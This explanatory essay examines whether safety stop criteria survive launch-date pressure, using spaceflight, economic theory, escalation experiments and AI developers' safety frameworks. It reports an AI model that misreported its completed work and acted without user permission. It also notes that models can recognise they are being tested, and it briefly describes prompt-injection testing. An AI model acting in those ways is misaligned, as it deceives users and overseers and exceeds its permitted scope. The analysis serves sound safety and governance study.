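# Launch Dates and Safety Stop Criteria: Whether Go or No-Go Rules Hold Under Schedule Pressure

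## Launch dates, stop criteria and what it means for a criterion to hold

Organisations that build spacecraft, drugs, public software or AI models usually work towards a launch date, and many also promise to hold the launch if safety tests go badly. A stop criterion is a condition for holding the launch that they write down before they know the test results. Shortly before the launch, the people in charge make a go or no-go decision by checking the results against the criteria.

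OpenAI was aiming to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In internal tests, its researchers found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it would go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI dropped the release on 28 September (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). OpenAI's annual conference for software developers opened the next day, 29 September.

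Here the company gave up the launch date rather than the criterion. Other organisations in similar positions have done the opposite, and telling which happened in a given case takes some care.

### The parts of a stop criterion

Spaceflight has the most formal version of the go or no-go decision. A NASA policy directive on launch readiness spreads the decision over several days. About three days before launch, the NASA Launch Manager chairs a flight readiness review at the launch site. No later than the day before launch, officials hold a launch readiness review, close the actions left over from the earlier meeting and sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness. The last step is a poll on whether to commit to the launch. Each step gives someone a chance to object, and the certificate records the names of people responsible for the decision.

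The stop criteria that feed into such a decision have five parts, and a weakness in any one of them can undo the rest.

A stop criterion first needs something to measure. NASA calls its stop criteria "launch commit criteria" and keeps a separate technical standard for lightning. It approved the current version in September 2023 (NASA, 2023). Launch teams don't have to work out during a countdown which features of the weather matter.

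A criterion also has a threshold, the point at which the measurement means "hold". It can be a number or a description. Among AI developers, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR. A number leaves less to argue about just before a launch, but it is of little use if the test is poor. A description can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but people then have to interpret it under pressure. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its threshold until it has "implemented appropriate safeguards", so whether it can deploy the model depends on what counts as "appropriate".

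Someone must also have the authority to decide. NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background* for the Space Shuttle separates requesting a hold from imposing one. All verbal requests for a hold went to the NASA Test Director, who managed the countdown clock, and could be made until 31 seconds before liftoff. The ground launch sequencer ran the end of the count, and its operator was responsible for a cutoff switch during the last nine minutes.

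A waiver is formal permission to proceed even though a stop criterion has been met. Most serious systems allow waivers because rules written years earlier will sometimes be wrong for the case at hand. The important questions are who can grant a waiver and whether it is recorded. NASA's plan for certifying the commercial spacecraft that carry its astronauts has one section on exceptions and another on formal dissents, so an engineer who loses the argument can formally register the disagreement.

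The last part is the condition for starting again, which organisations seem most inclined to leave vague. A week before it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as NPR reported. Only OpenAI can tell when that condition is met. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a smaller stop with a condition that an auditor could check, in which the company paused internal computing jobs that did not comply with a new set of safeguards until they did.

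It also matters what stops. A developer can hold back a public release while its staff keep using the model or training continues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Amazon for not committing to halt development and for leaving unclear whether "deployment" includes use inside Amazon.

### Three kinds of date

Launch dates differ in who sets them, who can move them and who pays when they slip.

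An internal target date is a plan known to the staff and perhaps a few partners. OpenAI's October date looks like one of these, since Zeff describes an aim for the "coming days or weeks" and mentions no public announcement. When a company misses an internal target, its revenue arrives later, it spends more on staff and computing, and the managers involved have to explain the delay. Customers lose nothing they had counted on and may never learn there was a date.

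When a company announces a launch date, customers, investors and suppliers plan around it. Missing the date hurts them and damages the company's reputation, especially that of the executives who chose it. Those executives often also make the go or no-go decision. The company also has to explain the delay, and companies don't like to say that safety tests went badly.

A legal deadline comes from a statute, a regulator, a court or a contract. A government may have to open an enrolment website on the day a new benefit begins, or a drug agency may have to answer an application within a fixed number of months. The people running the project generally cannot move the date themselves. If they miss it, the organisation is in breach, and citizens or patients have to wait for a service they are entitled to. Officials can therefore have a legal duty to launch when only an internal rule requires them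 to stop.

Schedule pressure is what a company, or the people deciding, stand to lose by missing the date. That loss is certain and immediate and falls mostly on the organisation, while the harm from a bad launch is uncertain, comes later and falls largely on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that AI developers bear only part of the potential losses from the risks they create. This imbalance is the main reason to doubt that goodwill alone will make an organisation keep its promise to stop. But delay can harm outsiders too. People can die waiting for a vaccine, so keeping to a schedule is sometimes in the public interest as well as the company's, and not every decision to keep a date is a moral failure.

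### What AI developers test before a release

Rocket engineers base their criteria on decades of launches, while AI developers are still working out what to measure. The tests AI developers run before a release fall into three groups.

Tests of dangerous capabilities assess what a model could help somebody do, or do by itself. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. One method is the uplift trial, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Anthropic ran such trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers use the results to help judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which they must strengthen protections or halt. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for example, is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological threat, beyond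 what the tools available in 2021 offered.

Alignment tests check how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it: whether it stays within the user's limits, respects security boundaries and reports truthfully on its work. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, OpenAI tested it in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as for Astra's own predecessor. OpenAI also introduced what it calls blocking alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before staff may use it.

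The remaining tests concern the strength of the safeguards, meaning refusals, monitoring, access limits and security. Testers play the attacker. In a prompt injection, for instance, they hide instructions in a web page or document and see whether the model obeys them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of its indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%. The choice of measure makes a great difference to what such figures mean. If attempts were independent of one another, a model with the older rate would get through 100 of them unbroken about 2% of the time and a model with the newer rate about 81% of the time, which is an enormous gain. Over 1,000 attempts the newer figure falls to about 12%. A threshold on the average rate and a threshold on surviving a persistent attacker could therefore give opposite answers about the same model. (Real attempts are not independent, so these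 are illustrations and not forecasts.)

None of these tests is as reliable as a pressure gauge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict risk in real use. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its own conduct results. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company added to its published caveats that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Teams that want to keep a launch date and teams that want to stop can both exploit this uncertainty.

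Safety frameworks connect an AI developer's tests to its launch decisions. In a framework, the developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do if it finds them. METR counted twelve companies with such frameworks in December 2025. Nine had set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Most of these promises began as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

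The typical rule in a framework has two steps. Let C be the model's measured capability, T the capability threshold, S the strength of the safeguards and R the strength required at that threshold. The developer must hold the launch when C ≥ T *and* S < R, so a model that crosses the threshold can still launch if its safeguards are strong enough. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack capability, and OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 after strengthening its protections. Whether the rule worked depends on whether S really was at least R, which is usually a softer judgement than whether C reached T. I expect schedule pressure to have most of its effect on the judgement about safeguards.

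The second document is the system card, a report of test results and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 card covers the work done to understand and mitigate the model's safety risks before deployment. Cards can change after publication. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card several times in its first month, once to correct health-related scores distorted by a misconfigured test, so anyone comparing a result with a criterion needs to know which version was current on the day of the decision.

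### When a criterion has held

A stop criterion has held if all of the following are true:

1. Somebody wrote it down before the results came in.
2. The results met it.
3. The organisation stopped the launch or changed it, for example into a restricted release, which limits who may use the product or which of its abilities are available.
4. Nobody loosened the text to let the launch through.
5. Work resumed only on a stated condition.

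This test is deliberately demanding. Without a text that predates the results, an organisation can describe any decision afterwards as the application of a principle. This is a real risk in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes, in a November update, that developers' risk thresholds are often implicit and show only in the response chosen, such as a delay or tighter access. If the results never met the criterion, the rule has neither failed nor been tested. A hold that ends without any condition may be only a postponement until attention moves elsewhere.

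A criterion counts as not having held if the launch went ahead unchanged under a waiver, even a properly granted one, or if the threshold was rewritten, however good the reasons. "Held" describes whether a rule constrained the decision, not whether the rule was good. People do learn from test results, and some criteria are badly drawn, so an organisation can be right to override a rule. It can also greatly harm people who needed the product by sticking to one. But if every well-argued exception counted as compliance, the evidence could not show whether rules bind under pressure.

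GPT-6.1 Astra shows how demanding the test is. OpenAI stopped the launch over a bad result, but the public record doesn't show whether it had a written criterion that required it to stop. Jain spoke of a bar, but the statement in NPR's report gives no figure for it. OpenAI's safety framework tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not deceiving users about finished work.

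### Why cases alone mislead

It is tempting to settle the matter by collecting cases. The difficulty lies in how cases come to public notice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 launches trigger a stop criterion. In 80 of them the organisation obeys the criterion and delays, and in 20 it launches anyway. Two of those 20 end in disaster, and government inquiries into both find that managers overrode a criterion. Companies announce eight of the 80 delays, because the delay would be visible anyway or because caution makes good publicity. Someone who read only the accident reports would see criteria fail every time, while someone who read only the press releases would see them hold every time. Neither could work out the true rate of 80%, because the 18 overrides that ended well and the 72 unannounced delays leave almost no public record.

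Cases where a developer quietly complied with a stop criterion are the hardest to find. A system card accompanies a release, so a model that a developer shelves may never get one. Engineers who know about a criterion can also fix a fault months before the review, so the criterion is never triggered. From outside, that looks the same as a criterion too lax to ever be triggered.

Zeff called the OpenAI decision "a rare case" of a major developer dropping a release over safety. Such cases might be rare because models seldom fail their tests, because developers seldom stop a release when a model fails, or because developers seldom disclose that they stopped one. Telling which explanation is right requires evidence collected regardless of outcome, such as experiments in which researchers impose schedule pressure themselves, or records of all an agency's decisions, not just the notorious ones.

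## Theory of how an announced date weakens a prior commitment

A company can adopt a stop criterion in good faith and still want to break it once the results are in, even if the people deciding care about safety as much as they did before. Their incentives on launch day differ from those they had when they wrote the rule. Economists have studied the effects of such changes since the 1950s.

### Why people break rules they meant to keep

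*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they know that once the houses are standing, the government's best choice will be to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. It makes the best choice available at each step and still gets the result it wanted to avoid.

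In the two-period version of the argument, other people act first (x₁) and the policymaker then chooses a policy (π₂). When choosing, the policymaker takes x₁ as given because it is in the past. A policymaker planning in advance would also consider the effect of π₂ on x₁, since people act on the policy they expect. The two choices are the same only if expectations don't affect people's actions, or if those actions don't affect the outcome.

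Product teams are in much the same position as the people building houses. Suppose that finishing the safeguards on time takes a team 15 units of effort, and that the team considers a missed launch as bad as spending 40 units. A team that expects the company to enforce its stop criterion will do the work. If it expects a waiver with probability w, skipping the work carries an expected loss of 40(1 − w), so the work is worth doing only while w is below 62.5%. Above that, the team skips the work, and on launch day managers have to choose between delaying the product and granting a waiver.

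The usual remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes or prevents breaking one's own rule. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would then cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so his refusal is believable. Schelling's real examples include time locks on bank vaults and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a recorded grade.

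Schelling also noticed that such devices can fail, since the seller can pay the third party to cancel the bet. A company that can amend its own safety rules can similarly release itself from its commitment, without having to pay anyone. Its reputation can serve as the pledge instead, but only if outsiders can see both the promise and whether the company kept it.

Anyone can check whether a product came out on its announced date. Few outsiders see the test results, and fewer still can judge whether "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The launch date is also a commitment device, and it is often stronger than the safety commitment because outsiders can more easily tell when it has been broken.

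The force of a commitment also depends on who is watching. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, uses "audience cost" for the harm a policymaker suffers when the people watching punish a broken commitment. Voters can punish severely but can't follow complicated excuses, while specialists can follow them but have less power to punish. Her example is France's promise to peg the franc to the German mark. After German unification, the government might have had good reason to abandon the peg, but voters would not have listened to the explanation. The customers and investors who watch a launch date are more like the voters, and the researchers who read system cards are more like the specialists. If so, a company that has to break either its launch date or its safety commitment will usually have more to fear from missing the date.

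### A cutoff for launching

A small model shows how large the effect can be. Let p be the probability that a launch causes harm, H the size of that harm as the decider counts it, and D the loss from delay. The decider launches if pH < D, so the cutoff is p = D/H. With H = 1,000 and D = 10, the decider launches when the risk is below 1%. Suppose the company writes down this 1% cutoff as its stop criterion.

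The company then announces a launch date. Delay now means breaking a public promise, which adds a loss A from damaged reputation and angry customers and raises the cutoff from D/H to (D + A)/H. With A = 30, the cutoff rises from 1% to 4%, although the product is no safer. If the risk estimated from the tests is 2%, the expected harm from launching is 20. Avoiding that harm by holding would have meant a loss of 10 before the announcement, but now means a loss of 40, so the same people who wrote the rule would rather launch.

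The announced date can lead the company to override the criterion only when the risk is between 1% and 4%. At 10% the company would stop with or without a rule, so stopping a launch after terrible results is weak evidence that the rule had any force, and moderately bad results are a better test.

Publishing the criterion helps because breaking it then also carries a penalty, B. The cutoff for launching in breach of the criterion becomes (D + A − B)/H, which returns to 1% only if B equals A. An audience of specialists would find it hard to impose a penalty that large.

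H is also the harm as the decider counts it. If the company expects to bear only a third of the damage, both cutoffs triple, to 3% without an announced date and 12% with one. Even without an announced date, such a company would want to launch at risks the public would reject.

### Ways a date can defeat a criterion

The model treats p as a known number. In practice it comes from tests that the company schedules and interprets itself, so a company that wants to keep its date has more options than openly breaking the rule:

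- It can shorten the test, which leaves less chance of finding a failure.
- It can reinterpret the result. Schelling's word for this is "casuistry", finding a reading of the old promise that permits what one now wants to do.
- It can grant a waiver.
- It can rewrite the rule before the decision.
- It can demand proof of danger where the rule demanded proof of safety.
- It can launch first and report later, when stopping would mean taking a product away from people who already use it.

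Waivers and rewritten rules usually leave documents. A shortened test or a generous reading of the results may leave none, and the official record will then show that the results never met the stop criterion. Anyone who counts waivers to measure schedule pressure will miss these cases.

A system that fails each independent trial with probability f has probability (1 − f)ⁿ of completing n trials without a failure. Setting this equal to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

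The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and about 5% after 60. A system whose true failure rate is 2%, twice what a 1% criterion allows, has a 0.2% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure and a 30% chance of completing 60.

Cutting the test short makes it harder to launch under a rule that requires proof of safety, but easier once the burden has shifted to proving danger. Sixty trials without a failure don't show whether the failure rate is above or below 1%, so a company that requires proof of safety has to hold the launch, while one that requires proof of danger can go ahead. Even two failures in 60 wouldn't be enough to prove danger, because a system with a true rate of 1% produces two or more about 12% of the time. It takes three failures, an observed rate of 5%, for a conventional significance test to reject a rate of 1%.

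Retesting can also weaken a criterion. A system that fails each independent run with probability 0.8 passes at least one of five runs with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Repeatedly analyzing the data of a clinical trial raises the same problem. A later pass is good evidence if engineers repaired the fault between runs. But if they change nothing that matters and report only the pass, the chance of missing the fault rises from 20% with one run to 67% with five. A rule that counts every run removes the problem.

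Reinterpretation is harder to quantify, but there is testimony about the temptation. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the safety framework at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The new version took effect in February 2026. Under the old framework, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down on its own if it found that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, and he had a reason to stress the pressure because he was arguing for looser rules. But the cutoff model also predicts this pressure. The more severe the consequence of a finding, the more people will want to avoid making it, so a very strict consequence can undermine the measurement that is supposed to trigger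 it.

### Restricted release

A restricted release can satisfy a stop criterion or evade it. If limiting the earlier product with a 2% risk to vetted customers cuts H from 1,000 to 200, expected harm falls from 20 to 4, below the original delay cost of 10. The company could defend this launch even if it had never announced a date.

That works only if the restriction reduces the specific danger the tests found. Vetting customers helps a lot against strangers who want help with a cyberattack, but it does little about a model that misreports its own work, because vetted customers get the same false reports. A release can also be restricted in name only, for instance when a "preview" admits nearly everyone, or when the company has already set the date for widening access regardless of what the first users find.

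Schedule pressure can also shorten a restriction that is sound in principle. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to model a lab that gives people who defend computer systems access to a new AI model before attackers get it. The lab weighs its own cost of delay against the defenders' welfare, so it may choose a head start shorter than the best one. No public data exist on those costs, so the paper varies them, and its result is better evidence that the bias is toward shorter head starts than of how large the bias is.

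### What rivals change

Competition raises D, since a company that launches late may lose customers for good. It can also lower the H that each company counts, because if any of several companies could cause the same catastrophe, each bears only part of the risk that its own speed adds.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models both effects in a race between three identical labs, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing gets them there in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule, and raises the probability of catastrophe from 4.1% to 75%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership before the other effect eliminates over 90% of that increase. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of it. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project,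 a forecasting group, so these figures show how the incentives interact and are not forecasts.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, and in the model each lab still gains just as much from going faster. In the terms used above, audits may improve the estimate of p but don't change D.

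Some developers go further and argue that a pause by one company can do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a developer that pauses to add safeguards while others carry on with weak ones. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe.

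A developer that justifies its launch by saying a careless rival will launch anyway has to show that pausing would raise the rival's risk by more than it removes. Suppose the careful developer's launch carries a 2% risk and the rival's carries 5%. If the rival launches either way, a pause by the careful developer lowers the combined risk from about 7% to 5%. The pause raises the combined risk only if it pushes the rival's own risk above about 7%, perhaps by sending it the customers, money and researchers that would have gone to the careful developer.

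Gan's results give some support to one lab pausing on its own. When one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals partly slow down too, and the risk falls, though by much less than under a common rule. But Gan's model assumes identical labs with fixed safety effort, so it leaves out the careless rival on whom the argument depends.

Other replies concern what happens to a company's rules once it accepts the argument. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that risk evaluation loses much of its value if a developer can't stop a release whatever the results. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the revised policy, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that the existence of worse companies will become an excuse for going ahead with almost anything. He adds that breaking promises makes later cooperation harder, both between labs and with governments. Karnofsky thinks there is little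 cooperation to lose, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

The disagreement is partly about how long a pause would last. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can stop for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This is close to an assumption, since the model takes a 12-month catch-up time as an input, but it shows why the length matters. A developer with any real lead can take a few weeks to repair a failed safeguard without being overtaken. The competition argument is much stronger against a pause of several years, the kind Karnofsky mainly had in mind.

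How far capabilities have run ahead of safety also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as research advances. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if they are somewhat above the threshold and race if they are far above it. If real companies behave like this, a criterion that triggers early is more likely to hold than one that triggers late.

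### The case for discretion

Kydland and Prescott thought that even well-meaning and competent policymakers need rules, because they run into the same problem as "stupid or evil" ones. But their argument assumes that somebody can choose a rule that works well, and people who write stop criteria often know little about the situation in which the criteria will apply. Orphanides (1999), at the US Federal Reserve, found that when discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is best only in some circumstances.

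AI developers have already faced this difficulty. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against help with chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The original thresholds were written in the expectation of a clearer line. He also warns that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will try to satisfy its wording while ignoring its purpose.

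A company that promises both a date and a level of safety is also guessing how fast its safety work will go. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a scenario in which the final AI system starts out 57 times too dangerous. Safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times, which takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months the deadline allows, even if all the company's computing power goes into it. The company can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a company that fixes either the date or the level of risk can't be certain of the other.

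Delay can also cause deaths. If D = 200 because patients are dying without a treatment, the cutoff, D/H, is 20%, and a decider who launches at a 2% risk is weighing the harm of delay against the harm of launching. The objectionable part of the earlier calculation was A, the company's loss from having announced a date. But an outsider can't easily tell D from A, and any company that wants to launch will describe its own losses as losses to the public.

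Deadlines can help safety. Without one, testing can continue for months while nobody decides what result would be good enough. A team that wants to launch in October and believes the criterion will be enforced has a strong reason to finish the safeguards by September. Karnofsky says something like this happened at Anthropic. He doubts the company would have made its models as hard to misuse for weapons without its framework. He thinks the pressure works when a target is ambitious but achievable, and that an unachievable target distorts the assessment of risk. Whether a date leads a team to finish its safeguards or managers to waive them therefore depends largely on what people expect to happen if the safeguards are late.

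### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets an organisation break its rule but imposes a penalty for doing so. Lohmann developed the idea for central banks in 1992 and restated it in her 2003 article. A government delegates monetary policy to a conservative central banker but can still override or dismiss that person if it accepts a political penalty. In ordinary times, overriding the banker isn't worth the penalty. In an extreme crisis it would be worth it, and the central banker, who knows this, gives way just enough to avoid being overridden.

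For a launch, an independent monitor could play the central banker's role. The monitor would be someone outside the project team who sees the results and can order a stop. The chief executive could overrule the monitor, but only in a signed public statement and with a personal penalty C. Overruling is worthwhile when D + A − pH > C. With the ordinary date above, D + A is 40, so C = 50 deters every override. If delay is causing deaths and D is 200, the gain from overruling at a 2% risk is 200 + 30 − 20 = 210, which exceeds C, so the chief executive overrules the monitor.

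In Lohmann's model, the government never has to override the central banker, because the central banker has already given way. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge a company from its lack of recorded overrides. Its monitor may be someone nobody dares to overrule, or someone who approves whatever the chief executive would have insisted on.

The penalty for invoking an escape clause also has to be real. Karnofsky expects that hardly anyone would be alarmed if an AI developer invoked one today, which would put the penalty C near zero. Even a clause with a large penalty weakens the rule if the company uses it often, because product teams come to expect the waiver and stop preparing for a hold. Kydland and Prescott suggested that governments keep rules simple, so that everyone can see a departure, and make them slow to change except in emergencies, for example by waiting two years before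 a new rule takes effect. A company could copy this by applying any loosened criterion only to launches it has not yet scheduled.

A commitment can survive exceptions. Lohmann notes that Germany's central bank regularly missed its announced monetary targets without damaging its reputation, because it explained each miss to specialists who could judge the excuse. An escape clause that states in advance which emergencies count lets outside experts make a similar judgment, such as distinguishing a shortage of medicine from a competitor's launch.

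## Experiments on decisions to stop a failing project

When a launch goes wrong, several pressures have usually been pushing it forward, and an investigator can rarely tell how much each one mattered. An experimenter can give the same bad results to two randomly chosen groups, change one feature of the situation for one group, and count how many people in each carry on. The count includes decisions that would never have made the news. Psychologists use these experiments to study escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action after it has started to fail. Most of the experiments concern products that lose money, not products that hurt people.

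### Staw's experiment and attempts to repeat it

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, gave 240 business students a story about a company with falling profits. Half played its financial officer and chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive an extra $10 million. The others read that somebody else had already chosen. Five years later in the story, the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

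Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it, on average, about $13 million of the next $20 million. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. The best use of the new money didn't depend on who had made the first decision, so Staw concluded that people were trying to justify their earlier choice.

In two later experiments by Schultze and colleagues (2012), people who were responsible for starting a project judged information about it in a way that favoured reinvesting, and this bias accounted for some of their extra commitment. A manager with this bias can believe that the results don't meet the stop criterion, and so continue the project without knowingly breaking the rule.

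Staw's result has been hard to replicate. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave a Polish translation of his story to 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had. The participants simply put more money into whichever division looked more promising. Earlier attempts they reviewed had found the effect in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing task, and among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's public record of replications lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022 in its entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A preregistered replication found partial support (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 2025).

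The Polish study wasn't an exact copy. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, and Białek and colleagues left this out because it might affect memory as well as commitment. They also ran the study as a survey without checking whether people had understood the story. Defending a choice in writing may be what commits people to it. If so, Staw's version is closer to the position of an executive who has announced a launch date and explained to customers why the product will be ready. But his $13 million is not a good measure of how strongly managers in general stick with failing projects.

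### Rules fixed in advance

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways of reducing people's commitment to a losing product. Two methods worked: setting minimum targets beforehand, and telling people they would be judged on how they made the decision, not its outcome. People judged on the outcome have a reason to continue while there is any hope of recovery, because stopping makes the failure final.

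Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments with senior executives, who showed a strong bias towards keeping a failing new product. They then tested five decision aids. Neither better information nor having executives commit at launch to their own decision rule helped much. Giving them a ready-made rule worked better, and handing the decision to somebody new worked slightly better still, but no aid removed the bias completely.

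The difference between a person's own rule and a ready-made one matters for AI developers because they write their own safety frameworks. For the company as a whole, a framework resembles the rule that executives chose for themselves, but for the manager of one model it may be closer to a ready-made rule, if that manager had no part in drafting it and can't get it changed. A chief executive who approves the framework, announces the launch date and makes the final decision gets little of the benefit that the experiments found.

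Two more recent experiments found that a ready-made rule can backfire. *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021) adapted materials from the earlier executive study for 128 MBA students, who read about a company that makes emission valves for cars. Some decided to launch a new valve, managed it for two years in the story and then had to decide whether to continue. The others took over a product someone else had launched. Half of each group read that the valve's market share had to be at least 25%. The share was 25.25% after one year but had fallen below the minimum, to 23.75%, after two. In a second experiment, with 129 students, the minimum was 10% and the final share was 9.5%, and students were told that a product below the minimum should be terminated.

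The percentages are the share of participants who continued with the product in Liang's experiments:

| Decision maker and rule | Share 23.75%, minimum 25% | Share 9.5%, minimum 10% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Launched the product, no minimum | 66.7% | 60% |
| Launched the product, minimum set | 76.7% | 65% |
| New decision maker, no minimum | 35.5% | 25% |
| New decision maker, minimum set | 68.8% | 56% |

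In every group that had a rule, more than half the participants broke it. New decision makers did much better than the original ones when there was no minimum, but most of that advantage disappeared when there was one.

Liang argues that students given a minimum treated it as a target and saw the valve's sales as just short of it, while students without one compared sales with the company's original, higher forecast and saw a failure. New decision makers who had a minimum rated the goal as more attainable (5.57 versus 4.53 on a nine-point scale) and the performance as less bad than those who had none.

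A less psychological explanation is also possible. A newcomer told that the minimum is 25% could infer that the company would be content with 25%, and 23.75% is not much less. The newcomer could reasonably treat this as information about the product's prospects and decide to continue. Under either explanation, people learn from a threshold how bad a result the organisation will tolerate, and a slightly worse result can then look minor.

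The samples were small. In the first experiment, the minimum raised the share of new decision makers who continued by 33 percentage points (95% interval about 10 to 57). For people who had launched the product themselves, the interval runs from a 13-point fall to a 33-point rise, so the experiment can't show whether the rule affected them. The second experiment is weaker evidence because its percentages and test statistics correspond to 94 participants, although 121 should have remained after exclusions.

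In both experiments the result was exactly 95% of the minimum. Liang didn't test a product that missed by half, where a rule might work much better. Still, as in the cutoff model, a stop criterion matters most when the miss is narrow.

Students who ignored the minimum faced no consequences and didn't have to sign a waiver or explain the decision to an independent monitor. These experiments therefore tested an unenforced written rule, and they give no reason to think that an enforced rule would also make people more likely to continue. They do suggest that an organisation shouldn't expect a written threshold to stop a launch by itself.

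A person can also plan how to approach a decision without choosing the answer in advance. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, asked people to make an if-then plan to think carefully at a critical point. In three experiments, two of them based on poker, people who made the plan were less likely to stick with a failing course. A launch readiness review serves roughly the same purpose by setting a point for careful thought, but poker players don't have colleagues waiting for their decision.

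Liang cites experiments on the "completion effect", in which people become keener to continue a project as it nears its end, even if they didn't start it. A go or no-go decision comes when the product is almost finished, so a new decision maker may also be keener to continue. An earlier review would reduce this effect but would have fewer test results to go on.

### What people learn from a lucky escape

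In the experiments described so far, the decision makers knew that the project was doing badly. After a near miss, when only chance has prevented a failure, decision makers may think the project is doing well.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project. The manager, short of time, had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. Participants read one of three versions, in which the manager made the same decisions but the outcome differed. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be at a favourable angle to the sun. In the third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success,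 but their ratings after the failure were clearly different.

They should have learned a lot from the near miss. Suppose that one spacecraft in five has a flaw that always causes trouble, and that the trouble destroys the spacecraft half the time. Before the first mission, the risk of losing the spacecraft is 10%. A near miss shows that this design has the flaw, so the risk on the next mission is 50% if nobody repairs it. A manager who counts the first mission as a success will feel safer even though the known risk is now five times as large.

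In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about earlier near misses, then asked everyone to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier one. They felt it was less dangerous, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. The researchers considered whether people were simply updating on the evidence, since a record without failures can justify a lower estimate. That participants could feel safer without lowering their estimate suggests that updating was not the whole explanation.

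If people can feel safer after a near miss while giving the same estimate of the risk, near misses should weaken a stop criterion based on that estimate less than one based on whether managers feel comfortable. This only helps if someone recalculates the risk after each event. Investigators have described a similar drift across many NASA flights as the normalisation of deviance, in which a known fault comes to seem acceptable because it has not led to disaster.

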